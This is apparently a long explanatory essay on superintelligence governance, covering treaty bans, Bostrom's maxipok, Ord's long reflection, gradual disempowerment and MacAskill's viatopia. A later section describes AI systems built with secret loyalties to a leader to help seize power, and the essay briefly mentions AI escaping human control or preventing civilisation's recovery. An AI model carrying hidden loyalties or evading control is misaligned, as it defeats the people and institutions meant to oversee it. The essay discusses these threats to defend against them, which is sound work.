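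China's internal politics are another uncertainty. *Local detours on a narrow path*, which examines ControlAI's plan, argues that the treaty would probably struggle there because it rests on unrealistic assumptions about how a one-party state works. The ban would also have to extend beyond the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think that if the two stopped without enforcing it elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

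### The power to enforce a ban

An organisation that could stop superintelligence everywhere would be very powerful. Under the MIRI draft, two governments could change the treaty for everyone, while the other members could only make recommendations. Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips. Governments would also acquire records of the chips and researchers in their own countries and could misuse them, especially where courts are weak.

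Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up with a controllable superintelligence and leave one to ten people in charge of it. That danger is serious, but it does not show that their treaty is the safest way to avoid it. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder treaty, in which a compute threshold triggers audits and strict oversight instead of a ban. This would concentrate less power but also do less to stop a company that passed its audits and then lost control of its AI.

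The clause on military strikes is the riskiest part of the draft. Its precedents include the Stuxnet worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. An attack on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war, whatever the two countries had promised about retaliation. The threat of strikes is most credible against weaker states, so restraint between China and the United States would depend on inspections and on their fear of superintelligence.

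### Political support

The Sanders bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. It would also make it American policy to seek international agreements. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but the Los Angeles Times considered it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. In September 2026, bipartisan agreement in Congress was limited to narrower oversight measures. One bill with sponsors from both parties would make developers keep a way to shut down their strongest models, and another would require independent audits and let the government intervene when a model posed a catastrophic risk.

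The wider coalition is unusually broad. The 2025 statement's signatories include Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. By June 2026, according to Miotti, more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers had joined in warning about superintelligence and calling for binding limits. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* credits the group with two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill. However, signing a statement is easy, and few of these lawmakers have had to justify the drawbacks of a ban to their voters.

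In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and the figure combines two different opinions. The poll is good evidence that the public is uneasy about superintelligence, but it does not show how many people would accept slower medical progress or a fall in the stock market to prevent it.

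The MIRI team does not expect governments to sign its treaty soon, and a negotiation as slow as that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty would last until the late 2030s. The team therefore recommends starting with measures that need less agreement, such as tracking chips, developing security features for them, sharing the locations of large data centres and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. Governments could use most of these to verify a slowdown as well as a ban. Locating the chips is the most urgent, since manufacturers make more of them every year, which makes a hidden stock harder to rule out.

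## Avoiding catastrophe first: existential security and the long reflection

A treaty that halted the development of superintelligence for 30 years would not settle what the world should do in that time or aim for afterwards. One answer is that governance should concentrate on preventing disasters that humanity could never undo, and leave the choice of long-term goals to later generations, who will know more. Bostrom formulated the best-known rule based on this view, and Ord developed the view into a plan.

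### Bostrom's rule and Ord's plan

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom advised anyone who wants to benefit humanity as a whole to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Under this rule, which he called maxipok, people compare policies by how much they change that probability. Bostrom contrasted this with always planning for the worst case, which would lead people to act as if the world were about to end, because nobody can rule out extinction tomorrow.

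Maxipok, which Bostrom offered as a rule of thumb, ranks options only by the probability that the future is at least tolerable, so it puts a 95% chance of a tolerable future above a 94% chance of a splendid one. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi object that the rule would favour a world government that removed a 1% risk of extinction, even if authoritarian control made the whole future 5% less valuable.

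Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) describes three ways of losing humanity's potential: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape. His plan for avoiding them is for humanity to reach existential security first, then hold a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best, and only then try to achieve its potential.

Existential security means that the risk is low and stays low. *What is existential security*, a summary of the idea on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Ord's example. If the risk fell to 1% a century and stayed there, civilisation would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time humans have already existed. If the risk instead fell by a tenth every century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe would be

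(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 90%.

The chance of lasting safety depends as much on the current level of risk as on how fast it falls. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. If that risk fell by a tenth each century, the chance of lasting safety would be only about 17%, but if it halved each century, the chance would be 70%. Ord therefore wants some work to address immediate dangers and some, at the same time, to build institutions that make later dangers unlikely. A pause in AI development is the first kind of work. It lowers the risk while it lasts, but provides lasting protection only if people use the time to solve the underlying problem.

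### The argument for this order

The case for putting security first rests on four premises:

1. Humanity can never recover from an existential catastrophe, but it can correct most other mistakes later.
2. The future that such a catastrophe would destroy could be extremely long and valuable.
3. Nobody yet knows which future would be best.
4. Waiting to find out would cost little.

If all four are true, governance should first make catastrophe unlikely, keep other choices open and decide on a destination afterwards.

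MacAskill supports the premise about ignorance with the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. People today probably make equally serious mistakes. The premise about waiting looks sound on an astronomical scale. Ord calculates that the expansion of the universe puts about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year, so a delay of 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of them. Bostrom's work on timing shows that people alive now would lose much more if the delay also withheld medical progress, but a reflection could allow new medicines and postpone only irreversible choices.

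The premise about correcting mistakes is the weakest, because some measures that provide security may be irreversible. Some questions also can't wait for the reflection. Ord writes that once humanity is safe "the rest can wait", but a review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* replies that the book raises several ethical debates that need to be settled now. For instance, governments have to decide how much people alive today should give up to protect those who may live later, and they can't do that without taking a position on what future lives are worth.

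### Would civilisation recover?

Maxipok gives a collapse much less weight than extinction if civilisation would recover from it, but nobody can tell in advance whether it would.

There are good reasons to expect survivors to rebuild. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, more than were alive when people built the first cities. Ord notes that people have founded civilisations independently at least seven times. Survivors would have advantages those founders lacked, including libraries, ruined cities full of refined metal, and crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people without ending its civilisation, and Hiroshima regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bomb.

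These examples are weaker evidence than they look. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, but survivors of a global collapse would have no outside help. Farming and cities appeared independently in several places, but the industrial revolution began only once, so nobody knows how likely a second one would be. The first one also ran on easily accessible coal, much of which has since been mined. MacAskill thinks recovery is likely, but in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) he gives this depletion as a reason to leave some coal in the ground. Survivors might industrialise with charcoal and water power, though probably more slowly.

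The chance of recovery also depends on what caused the collapse. A pandemic eventually ends, and most of the soot from a nuclear war would leave the atmosphere within about ten years. But an AI system that had brought down civilisation and was still running could prevent anyone from rebuilding. Past recoveries therefore give us the least reason to expect recovery from a collapse caused by AI that people had lost control of.

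A civilisation that recovered from collapse would have to invent nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI again, and survive them. Suppose the chance of recovery is 90% and the second attempt carries the one-in-six risk of existential catastrophe that Ord estimates for this century. The chance of losing the long-run future after a collapse would then be 10% + 90% × 1/6 = 25%.

The values of a society rebuilt after a collapse are even harder to predict than its technology. Some historians think the abolition of slavery depended on particular campaigners and circumstances. If they are right, a rebuilt industrial society might keep slaves. Scarcity could also help rulers who promise order at the expense of freedom. Survivors might instead be more careful than people are today, because they would know what dangerous technology had done. There is almost no evidence either way, since no industrial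 civilisation has collapsed and recovered.

A simple formula shows how much these disagreements matter for policy. Let *q* be the probability that civilisation recovers from a collapse, and *d* the share of the future's value that would still be lost after a recovery, through worse values or renewed dangers. The expected loss from a collapse is then 1 − *q* + *qd* of the value of the future. If *q* is 95% and *d* is zero, the expected loss is 5%, so on the impersonal view preventing extinction is 20 times as important as preventing a collapse. If *q* is 70% and *d* is 20%, the expected loss is 44%, and preventing extinction is only a little over twice as important.

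We can use the same approach to value work that helps people recover from a collapse. If the chance of a collapse this century is 10%, and *d* is zero, raising the chance of recovery from 90% to 95% would save half a percentage point of the future's value, as much as cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.5%. Someone who already thinks recovery is 99% likely has little to gain from such work and should concentrate on preventing extinction, while someone less confident should fund seed banks, printed technical manuals and ways to grow food without sunlight. Emergency food is worth funding even for someone confident of recovery, because it would save people alive today and might stop a disaster from becoming a collapse.

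### Policies that people with different goals can accept

Preventing catastrophe is an appealing goal partly because people with very different goals can agree on it. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for other policies with this advantage. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change the views people already hold, rather than arguing for one ethical theory.

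Bostrom and his co-authors use what they call a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point, like a weather map that shows the wind. They consider how a special circumstance created by superintelligence should change the importance someone gives to a value, given how important that person considers it now. For example, a socialist and a libertarian value economic equality very differently and will probably still disagree after taking the circumstance into account. But if it gives both of them a reason to care more about equality than they did before, they can agree on the direction of change.

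Their recommendations fall into four groups.

| Group | Features of superintelligence | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous possible gains and a risk of extinction | Quick but safe progress, little disruption, and the ability to stabilise the world if coordination fails |
| Allocation | A risk to everyone, with wealth and power that might go to a few | Benefits for everyone, generosity where it is cheap, and no needless upheaval |
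| Population | Digital minds that might suffer and would be cheap to copy | Protection from mistreatment and coordinated rules about creating new minds |
| Process | Unfamiliar problems and little time to solve them | Wisdom, technical understanding, fast decisions and adaptable laws |

The recommendation that everyone should benefit shows how the method works. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would still share the risk of extinction. Many people already think that anyone who endangers others for profit owes them something. Nobody could compensate the girl after an extinction, so she should receive a share of the gains if things go well, a reason that is stronger the more someone cares about fairness.

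Even people who don't care about fairness may want to share the gains from AI as a form of insurance, because nobody knows for certain who will control superintelligence, and most people would prefer a secure income to a small chance of owning everything. Sharing could also become very cheap. If the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, which is about six doublings, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year. World output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, and at that rate six doublings would take about two centuries. But the economist Robin Hanson has argued that human-level AI could make the economy double every year or even every month.

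The insurance argument gets weaker as the winners become easier to guess. When Bostrom and his co-authors began their paper in 2016, the winners were still fairly hard to predict. Ten years later, the leading companies are nearly all in the United States or China, and their owners have less reason to insure themselves against somebody else's success. Governments that want to share the gains should therefore try to agree early on how to do it.

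The method also doesn't settle the hardest disputes. The efficiency group includes a recommendation to take drastic measures if nothing else would prevent a global catastrophe, and these might include intensive surveillance or a single global authority. The allocation group includes a warning against concentrating power. The recommendations are consistent because the drastic measures are conditional, but people who disagree about whether the condition holds will disagree about what to do. An arrow also shows only which direction policy should move, not how far, so a libertarian who accepts that AI calls for somewhat more regulation may still reject every proposed treaty.

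### Losing influence without a collapse

Even if governments prevented every sudden disaster, people could still lose control of the future, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to spread them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. The changes also reinforce one another, for example when companies that hardly employ anyone use their wealth to influence legislation. This could happen without an AI rebelling or anyone intending it, because each step could be a reasonable response to competition. Kulveit and his colleagues consider the outcome an existential catastrophe if people can never regain their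 influence.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that democracies would let this happen. If AI took most people's jobs, most voters would want the state to tax AI profits and share out the money. The recipients would still be the economy's main customers, so companies would still have to produce what they wanted.

*Gradual Disempowerment* anticipates part of this reply. A state that lived on taxes from AI would have little incentive to represent its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Goldstein and Salib answer that the theory of such "rentier states" applies to governments that live on income from abroad and own its source. If citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them to pay tax, and they could threaten to stop production. Goldstein and Salib cite Norway, which has great oil wealth and a government that still answers to its voters.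 They also think wages might rise, since even superhuman AI would leave some work to people if it had more valuable things to do. This argument would fail if people and AI competed for the same scarce resources, such as energy.

This is a good reply to the claim that democracies are bound to decay, but it is less reassuring about how easily they could decay. Once AI does most of the work, its owners could gain power by threatening to stop production, while everyone else would have only a vote. Votes would count for less if the government had also automated its police and army. Norway was also a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969. Its example suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden unearned wealth, and that countries should strengthen their institutions and spread the ownership of AI widely before most work is automated.

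Maxipok covers gradual disempowerment in principle, because it applies to any permanent loss of potential, though advocates of a worthy successor might not regard a world run by AI as a loss. In practice, most emergency plans would miss it. Nothing escapes from a laboratory and no model crosses a threshold, so governments would have no obvious moment to act. They would need to track slower signs, such as workers' share of national income, the number of people who own a stake in AI, and the number of official decisions that a human can still veto.

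### Could anyone keep a long reflection going?

Proposed lengths for the reflection range from centuries to a million years. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes MacAskill, who pictures perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is of value. Their technology would be far better than today's, but they would not settle the stars or commit civilisation to one course.

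In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) argues that only a world government could enforce a long reflection. Within a few decades, ordinary choices about work, family and technology add up to changes that nobody could practically reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more control than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic. People would also get used to a static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block it for ever. On Bostrom's definition, an endless reflection could itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach its potential.

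Goldstein and Salib make a similar point about growth. At 3% a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years, so a society that wanted to think for 200 years before such a transformation would have to stop growing. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that stopping growth might also make the reflection worse. Japan closed itself off from most of the world for more than two centuries, and this produced no great advance. People may also learn some moral truths only by living with the effects of change.

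Competition could also end the reflection early. The first group to settle the galaxy might gain so much that it would rather break the agreement than wait. Stocker points out that the more likely a breach seems, the less anyone gains by waiting, so the fear of a breach could cause one. He thinks only an authoritarian government could hold everyone back, and creating one is the kind of decision the reflection was supposed to consider. He sees the same problem in the earlier stage, reaching existential security. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, so humanity would have made some of its largest choices before it began to reflect on them.

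In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter replying to Hanson accepts that an endless reflection is a real danger but thinks destruction by AI would be worse. The commenter adds that most human societies changed very slowly before the industrial revolution, so people may adapt to a static world better than Hanson expects. This second point answers the claim that a long reflection would be unbearable, but not the claim that it would need an oppressive government.

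A more promising reply is to make the reflection narrower. Hanson allows that the world might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Governments could postpone a short list of choices, such as permanent claims to resources in space or AI systems with goals that nobody can change, and let everything else develop. They did something similar with the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which froze seven countries' territorial claims and has held for more than 60 years without a world government. But cheating might be far more profitable in space than in Antarctica, where there was little to gain. A narrow moratorium is therefore realistic only while the profits remain distant, or if inspectors can detect a breach early.

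AI might also make the reflection short. Stocker cites estimates that all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. But somebody would first have to build the machine and decide how it should reason, and those decisions could determine its conclusions. *The Long (Self-)Correction* warns that people tend to accept partial solutions too readily, for instance by assuming it would be enough for AI to obey humans or for the right people to win the AI race.

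Society would also have to decide how much authority to give the AI's conclusions. Goldstein and Salib see two options. Governments could impose the conclusions on everyone, which would be illiberal, or the AI could defend them in public debate like anyone else, in which case people might reject them. The second option fits Ord's plan better, because a reflection is worth little if it leads to a future people have not come to accept.

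On short timelines, the main problem is the order of Ord's stages. *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports the argument that efforts to reduce risk constantly close off options, so it makes little sense to treat security and reflection as separate stages. If transformative AI arrives within ten years, companies and governments will have to choose its goals and who controls it before any reflection can begin. The sensible plan is then to pursue security and reflection at the same time and to prefer security measures that people can undo. On these grounds, an inspection system that expires unless governments renew it is better than a permanent authority, even if the authority would be slightly safer.

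### Who decides what counts as a catastrophe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small, unrepresentative group has built its own ideals into the field's definition of existential risk, including the belief that humanity should develop the most advanced technology it can and spread through space. Policymakers who accept the definition also accept those ideals, which most people have never considered. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable, and to give the public much more say.

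Bostrom's 2013 paper gives this objection some force. It counts permanent stagnation, including a future where humanity survives but never develops technology close to its physical limits, as an existential catastrophe. A peaceful, democratic world that chose to stop at the technology of 2050 and lasted a billion years would qualify as a catastrophe, though many people would call it a success.

Defenders of maxipok can reply that hardly anyone needs a theory of humanity's potential in order to oppose extinction or a global tyranny, and that the case for preventing these doesn't depend on the disputed examples. They can add that today's voters may neglect future generations, who have no vote. Both points are fair, but they support a narrower rule than maxipok, covering only outcomes that nearly everybody rejects. Experts would still estimate how likely a given policy is to prevent an engineered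 pandemic. But a citizens' assembly is at least as well placed as a philosophy department to judge whether a contented world that stops developing has suffered a catastrophe, because that is a question about values.

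## Keeping a good future reachable: MacAskill's viatopia

Bostrom's maxipok rule does not distinguish between a barely tolerable future and a magnificent one. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) objects that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still lose most of what it might have achieved. He wants governance to make survival more likely and also to improve the futures in which people survive.

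### Survival multiplied by flourishing

The series treats the expected value of the future as roughly *S* × *F*. *S*, for surviving, is the probability that nothing happens this century to destroy nearly all of the future's value. *F*, for flourishing, is the average value of the future if humanity survives, on a scale from 0 for extinction to 100% for a "best feasible" future. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

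MacAskill says that raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. This is true for only one value of *S*. With no risk left, the future would be worth 1 × 10%. With *F* at 12.5% and the risk unchanged, it would be worth *S* × 12.5%. These are equal when

*S* = 10/12.5 = 80%.

MacAskill's own estimates are close to these numbers. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would add two percentage points, while raising *F* to 100% would add 72, or 36 times as much. In general, the ratio of the second gain to the first is *S*(1 − *F*)/(*F*(1 − *S*)).

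| Chance of surviving | Value if humanity survives | Gain from perfect flourishing, compared with certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

Flourishing has more room for improvement than survival whenever *F* is lower than *S*. If *F* were 90% and *S* were 80%, removing the risk would be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future, so the argument depends on *F* being low.

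The model also leaves out the chance of surviving later centuries after surviving this one. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) starts with this chance as a third factor but assumes that nobody today can change it, so the factor drops out of every comparison. The institutions in Ord's plan for existential security are meant to change that chance, so the model undervalues them.

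*F* is hard to estimate partly because of what the percentages mean. A future has a value of 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks a free, peaceful and happy world would be better than that gamble must value it at more than 10%. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that someone might think a gamble better and still consider it wrong to impose on other people. A reply in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a low score need not mean a bad future, since our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score close to zero and still be far better than the present.

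Two further arguments lower the estimated value of survival. The first is that a world that needs rescuing from catastrophe is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and *F* at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and *F* at 1%. If a rescue was needed, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The expected value of *F* then falls from 10% to 1.9%, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth as much as it would be if *F* were 10%.

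The other argument is that another civilisation might replace ours. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill guesses that if humans died out but most other mammals did not, another species would probably build a civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. He also puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50%. If their civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction might be worth 75% less than it seems. There is almost no evidence for these guesses, and replacement would be no comfort to anyone who cares about human beings in particular.

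### A narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, defines a "eutopia" as a future at least 90% as good as the best feasible one, and argues that few of the likely futures would come close. It tests the idea on a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything they like as long as they don't harm others. This world has no war, little animal suffering and a restored natural environment.

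Even this society could be making an enormous moral mistake. Its people might own conscious digital minds the way people own software today. Or they might fill the world with blissful beings who know and achieve nothing, which would be ideal if only pleasure matters but a terrible waste if knowledge and achievement matter too. They might not notice the mistake, just as people in past societies often saw nothing wrong with slavery.

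The essay represents this fragility by treating value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. The published figures fit a model with five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Three quarters of futures would score below 3.4%, and only one in a thousand would score above 48%. A future that was perfect on four factors but scored 0.1 on the fifth would score 10% overall.

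This result comes mostly from multiplying the factors. With two factors the average would be 25%, and if value were the mean of the factors instead of their product, the average would be 50% for any number of factors. Multiplying makes sense for some goods, since severe chronic pain can ruin a life that is otherwise going well. It is less convincing for diversity. A world of free and happy people who were all rather alike would be missing something, but few would call it nearly worthless.

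On some moral views, the size of a civilisation also matters. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, an ideal civilisation confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. Someone who thinks one flourishing planet would already achieve most of what matters will count many more futures as close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill find most versions of this view implausible, but whether *F* is 1% or 90% depends more on this disagreement than on any forecast.

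### Whether people will agree on what is good

People could still hit a narrow target if they aimed at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) examines the hope that future generations will discover what is best and want to bring it about.

Today's widespread agreement on health, wealth and freedom is weak evidence for this. These goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them while disagreeing about what they are for. Two people who set off from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Past moral progress is not much better evidence. Many groups won their rights by protesting and organising. Chickens can't do that, and neither can digital minds trained never to complain. People with modern values will also naturally judge that history has been moving in the right direction.

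Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, but people would still have to want their advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook. Greater wealth might make people more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year. That is about 6% of the $800 billion a year that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

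Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. If most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible, the majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. The bargain fails if a small group already controls everything, or if one side can extort concessions by threatening to create things the other finds horrifying. The essay's arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of *F* from below 1% to 5–10%, though this is a considered judgment that nobody can test.

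### Choices that last

Even if good futures are rare, steering towards one is pointless if later events cancel the effect. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that the effect could last, because superintelligence could remove the things that have always upset long-term plans, such as the deaths of rulers, rebellions and unexpected inventions.

A government could make a constitution permanent by training an AI to understand and enforce it, giving that AI control over the police and armed forces, and storing copies in several places. It would then reload the original from time to time to check that later versions still had the same goals. It could also ask the original what the constitution meant, as if the American Supreme Court could ask James Madison. Rulers who no longer aged could also stay in power indefinitely, and whoever settled a star system first might hold it for ever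 if defence there was easier than attack.

A regime would not need all this technology at the start. A world government that could keep power for ten years might use that time to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this process "lock-in escape velocity".

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* accepts that events this century could have lasting effects but objects that MacAskill gives no evidence that anyone can predict whether those effects will be good. Narrowing the range of possible futures might leave their average value unchanged. The objection is strong against detailed plans for dividing up the galaxies but weaker against efforts to prevent a dictatorship, because a ruler who never hears criticism is less likely to correct mistakes, and people who seize absolute power tend to be unusually cruel.

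### A century of change in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that preparation is urgent because AI that can do research might produce a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. Governments would have to deal with new weapons, AI-enabled coups, a rush for resources in space and machines that might be conscious, all in quick succession. The EU took three years and three months to bring its AI Act into force. At ten times the normal speed, more than 32 years of technological change would happen in that time. The events of the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would take about 31 hours.

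Early work on these problems can still be valuable, even if superintelligent advisers will later understand them better. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* grants that the prospect of such advisers often greatly reduces the value of early work, perhaps by 90%. But some problems will arrive before the advisers do, and some opportunities to act will have closed by then. Early work can also affect how soon governments get good AI advice and whether they use it.

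Aiming for viatopia helps separate urgent decisions from those that can wait. Governments need to decide early who controls the project that builds superintelligence, because its founders will choose whom the system obeys. They also need rules about the loyalty of military AI before armies depend on it, and officials need practice with AI advisers before an emergency. The final division of distant galaxies can wait for better advice, as long as nobody claims them before then.

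### A waystation instead of a destination

MacAskill named this goal viatopia in the 2025 series and devoted an essay to it in January 2026. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* defines viatopia as a waystation where society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. Lost hikers can still agree to climb to higher ground and look around. Similarly, a society may be able to tell what would put it in a good position without knowing where it should end up.

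Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill objects that writers since Plato have described perfect societies that later readers found appalling, and ours would probably appall later readers too. He also rejects the opposite approach of solving the most urgent problem, then the next, which the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. This works well when problems arrive one at a time, but superintelligence would bring many at once. A government that had to choose between faster cures and a safer pace would need some idea of what future it wanted.

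MacAskill describes viatopia using the philosopher John Rawls's term "primary goods", which means things that rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include wealth, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to avoid wars and make mutually beneficial trades. A viatopia would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and make decisions in ways that let better arguments win. It would need enough stability to protect these arrangements. The long reflection is one possible version, but a viatopia need not last as long.

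MacAskill also defines a viatopia numerically, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On his illustrative numbers, the present world scores 8%. But a world that could end in the best feasible future or in extinction, with a 50% chance of each, would qualify, and few people would call that a safe place to stop and think. The list of conditions is therefore a better guide for governments than the number.

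### Preventing autocracy

Concentrated power threatens nearly every condition on the list. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) draws on work by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who identify three ways AI could help someone seize power. Developers could make systems openly loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They could also build a secret loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI that excels at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

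To guard against these dangers, military AI should obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts should test it for hidden loyalties. Armed forces should buy from several suppliers, so that no single company can corrupt the whole system. Strict security should limit what even a company's senior executives can do with its models. More than one branch of government should oversee how the state uses these models.

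Power should also be spread between countries. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control essential parts of the chip supply chain, which would give them leverage early in an intelligence explosion. The leading country might share power as insurance. MacAskill thinks 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it.

MacAskill concedes that, on the multiplicative model, a single decision-maker can be better than many. If one ruler made all five important decisions, and did equally well or badly on each, the average value of the future would be about 17%, compared with 3% when the five are independent. Each decision would be no better on average, but the good ones would occur together. MacAskill still resists favoring a single ruler because people who seek power overestimate their own virtue, and because trade between moral views requires several views to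 hold some power. Both are good reasons, and they show that the multiplicative model alone is a poor guide to designing constitutions.

### Institutions that expire

MacAskill wants every major new law and institution of this period to end after a fixed term unless its members renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar limit of 19 years in a letter to James Madison, so that no generation could bind the next. Fixed terms are most useful for the issues today's decision-makers understand least, such as AI rights, space, and the control of an international AGI project.

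Laws set to expire after a fixed number of years may last too long when progress is fast. If a decade contains a century of progress, a 20-year term would span two centuries' worth of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire once the world had carried out a certain amount of computation. Reviews would then come sooner when AI was advancing quickly, but somebody would have to measure the total computation, which the chip registers in the treaty proposals would help with.

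MacAskill's model for an international project is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States had most of the technology, and other countries feared being stuck as junior partners. The founders therefore signed only interim agreements in 1964, which made other countries more willing to join. Negotiations for a permanent agreement began in 1969, and it took effect in 1973. It capped any member's share of the votes at 40%, down from the roughly 61% that the American member had held at the start.

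An AGI project could begin as Intelsat did, with the United States and some allies sharing control under a charter that expired after a few years. But the American government could accept giving up control of Intelsat because satellites did not let it dominate its partners. Whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore the expiry date. Intelsat's interim rule also lasted nine years, which would be a very long time during an intelligence explosion. A project could reach lock-in escape velocity well before its first review.

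Even in ordinary times, political pressure can determine whether a temporary law lasts. In 2001, after the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act with 16 surveillance powers due to expire in 2005. By March 2006 it had made 14 of them permanent. But its 1994 ban on assault weapons lapsed on schedule after ten years, because opponents only had to block a renewal. Governments tend to keep temporary powers they like, while temporary restraints on powerful interests are easy to end. It is therefore safer to put an expiry clause on a body that holds emergency powers than on a rule that protects people, or AI systems, with little influence.

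Partners could make expiry harder to evade by keeping control of something the project needed, such as chip-making equipment, but only until the project could make its own. AI systems that could enforce a permanent constitution could enforce an expiry date just as well, but the partners would have to verify that the systems had that goal, and nobody can yet do this reliably.

### Space, AI rights and better deliberation

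Resources in space matter for the balance of power on Earth. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country or company that captured even a little of it could outgrow all its rivals without fighting them. MacAskill expects the default to be "seizers keepers", in which whoever arrives first owns what they find. He would delay large claims through a treaty, or through a rule that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A new law on asteroid mining could also require international agreement before anyone claimed resources beyond the solar system. Few companies would bother to oppose such a clause today, but it would be much harder to add once they had plans to go there.

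AI rights are difficult because both extremes could go badly. If people own all digital minds and some of them can suffer, the result could be a huge moral catastrophe. If digital minds can vote, they could soon outnumber humans and take control of every democracy. MacAskill doesn't know the right answer, but he wants public discussion to cover economic and political rights as well as welfare, and he wants the first decisions to be temporary. A right to payment would give AI systems a reason to cooperate, and would slow an intelligence explosion by making their labour more expensive. But granting rights too early could make it easier for AI to escape human control. He also expects companies to train their systems not to ask for rights, so we could conclude little from a lack of complaints.

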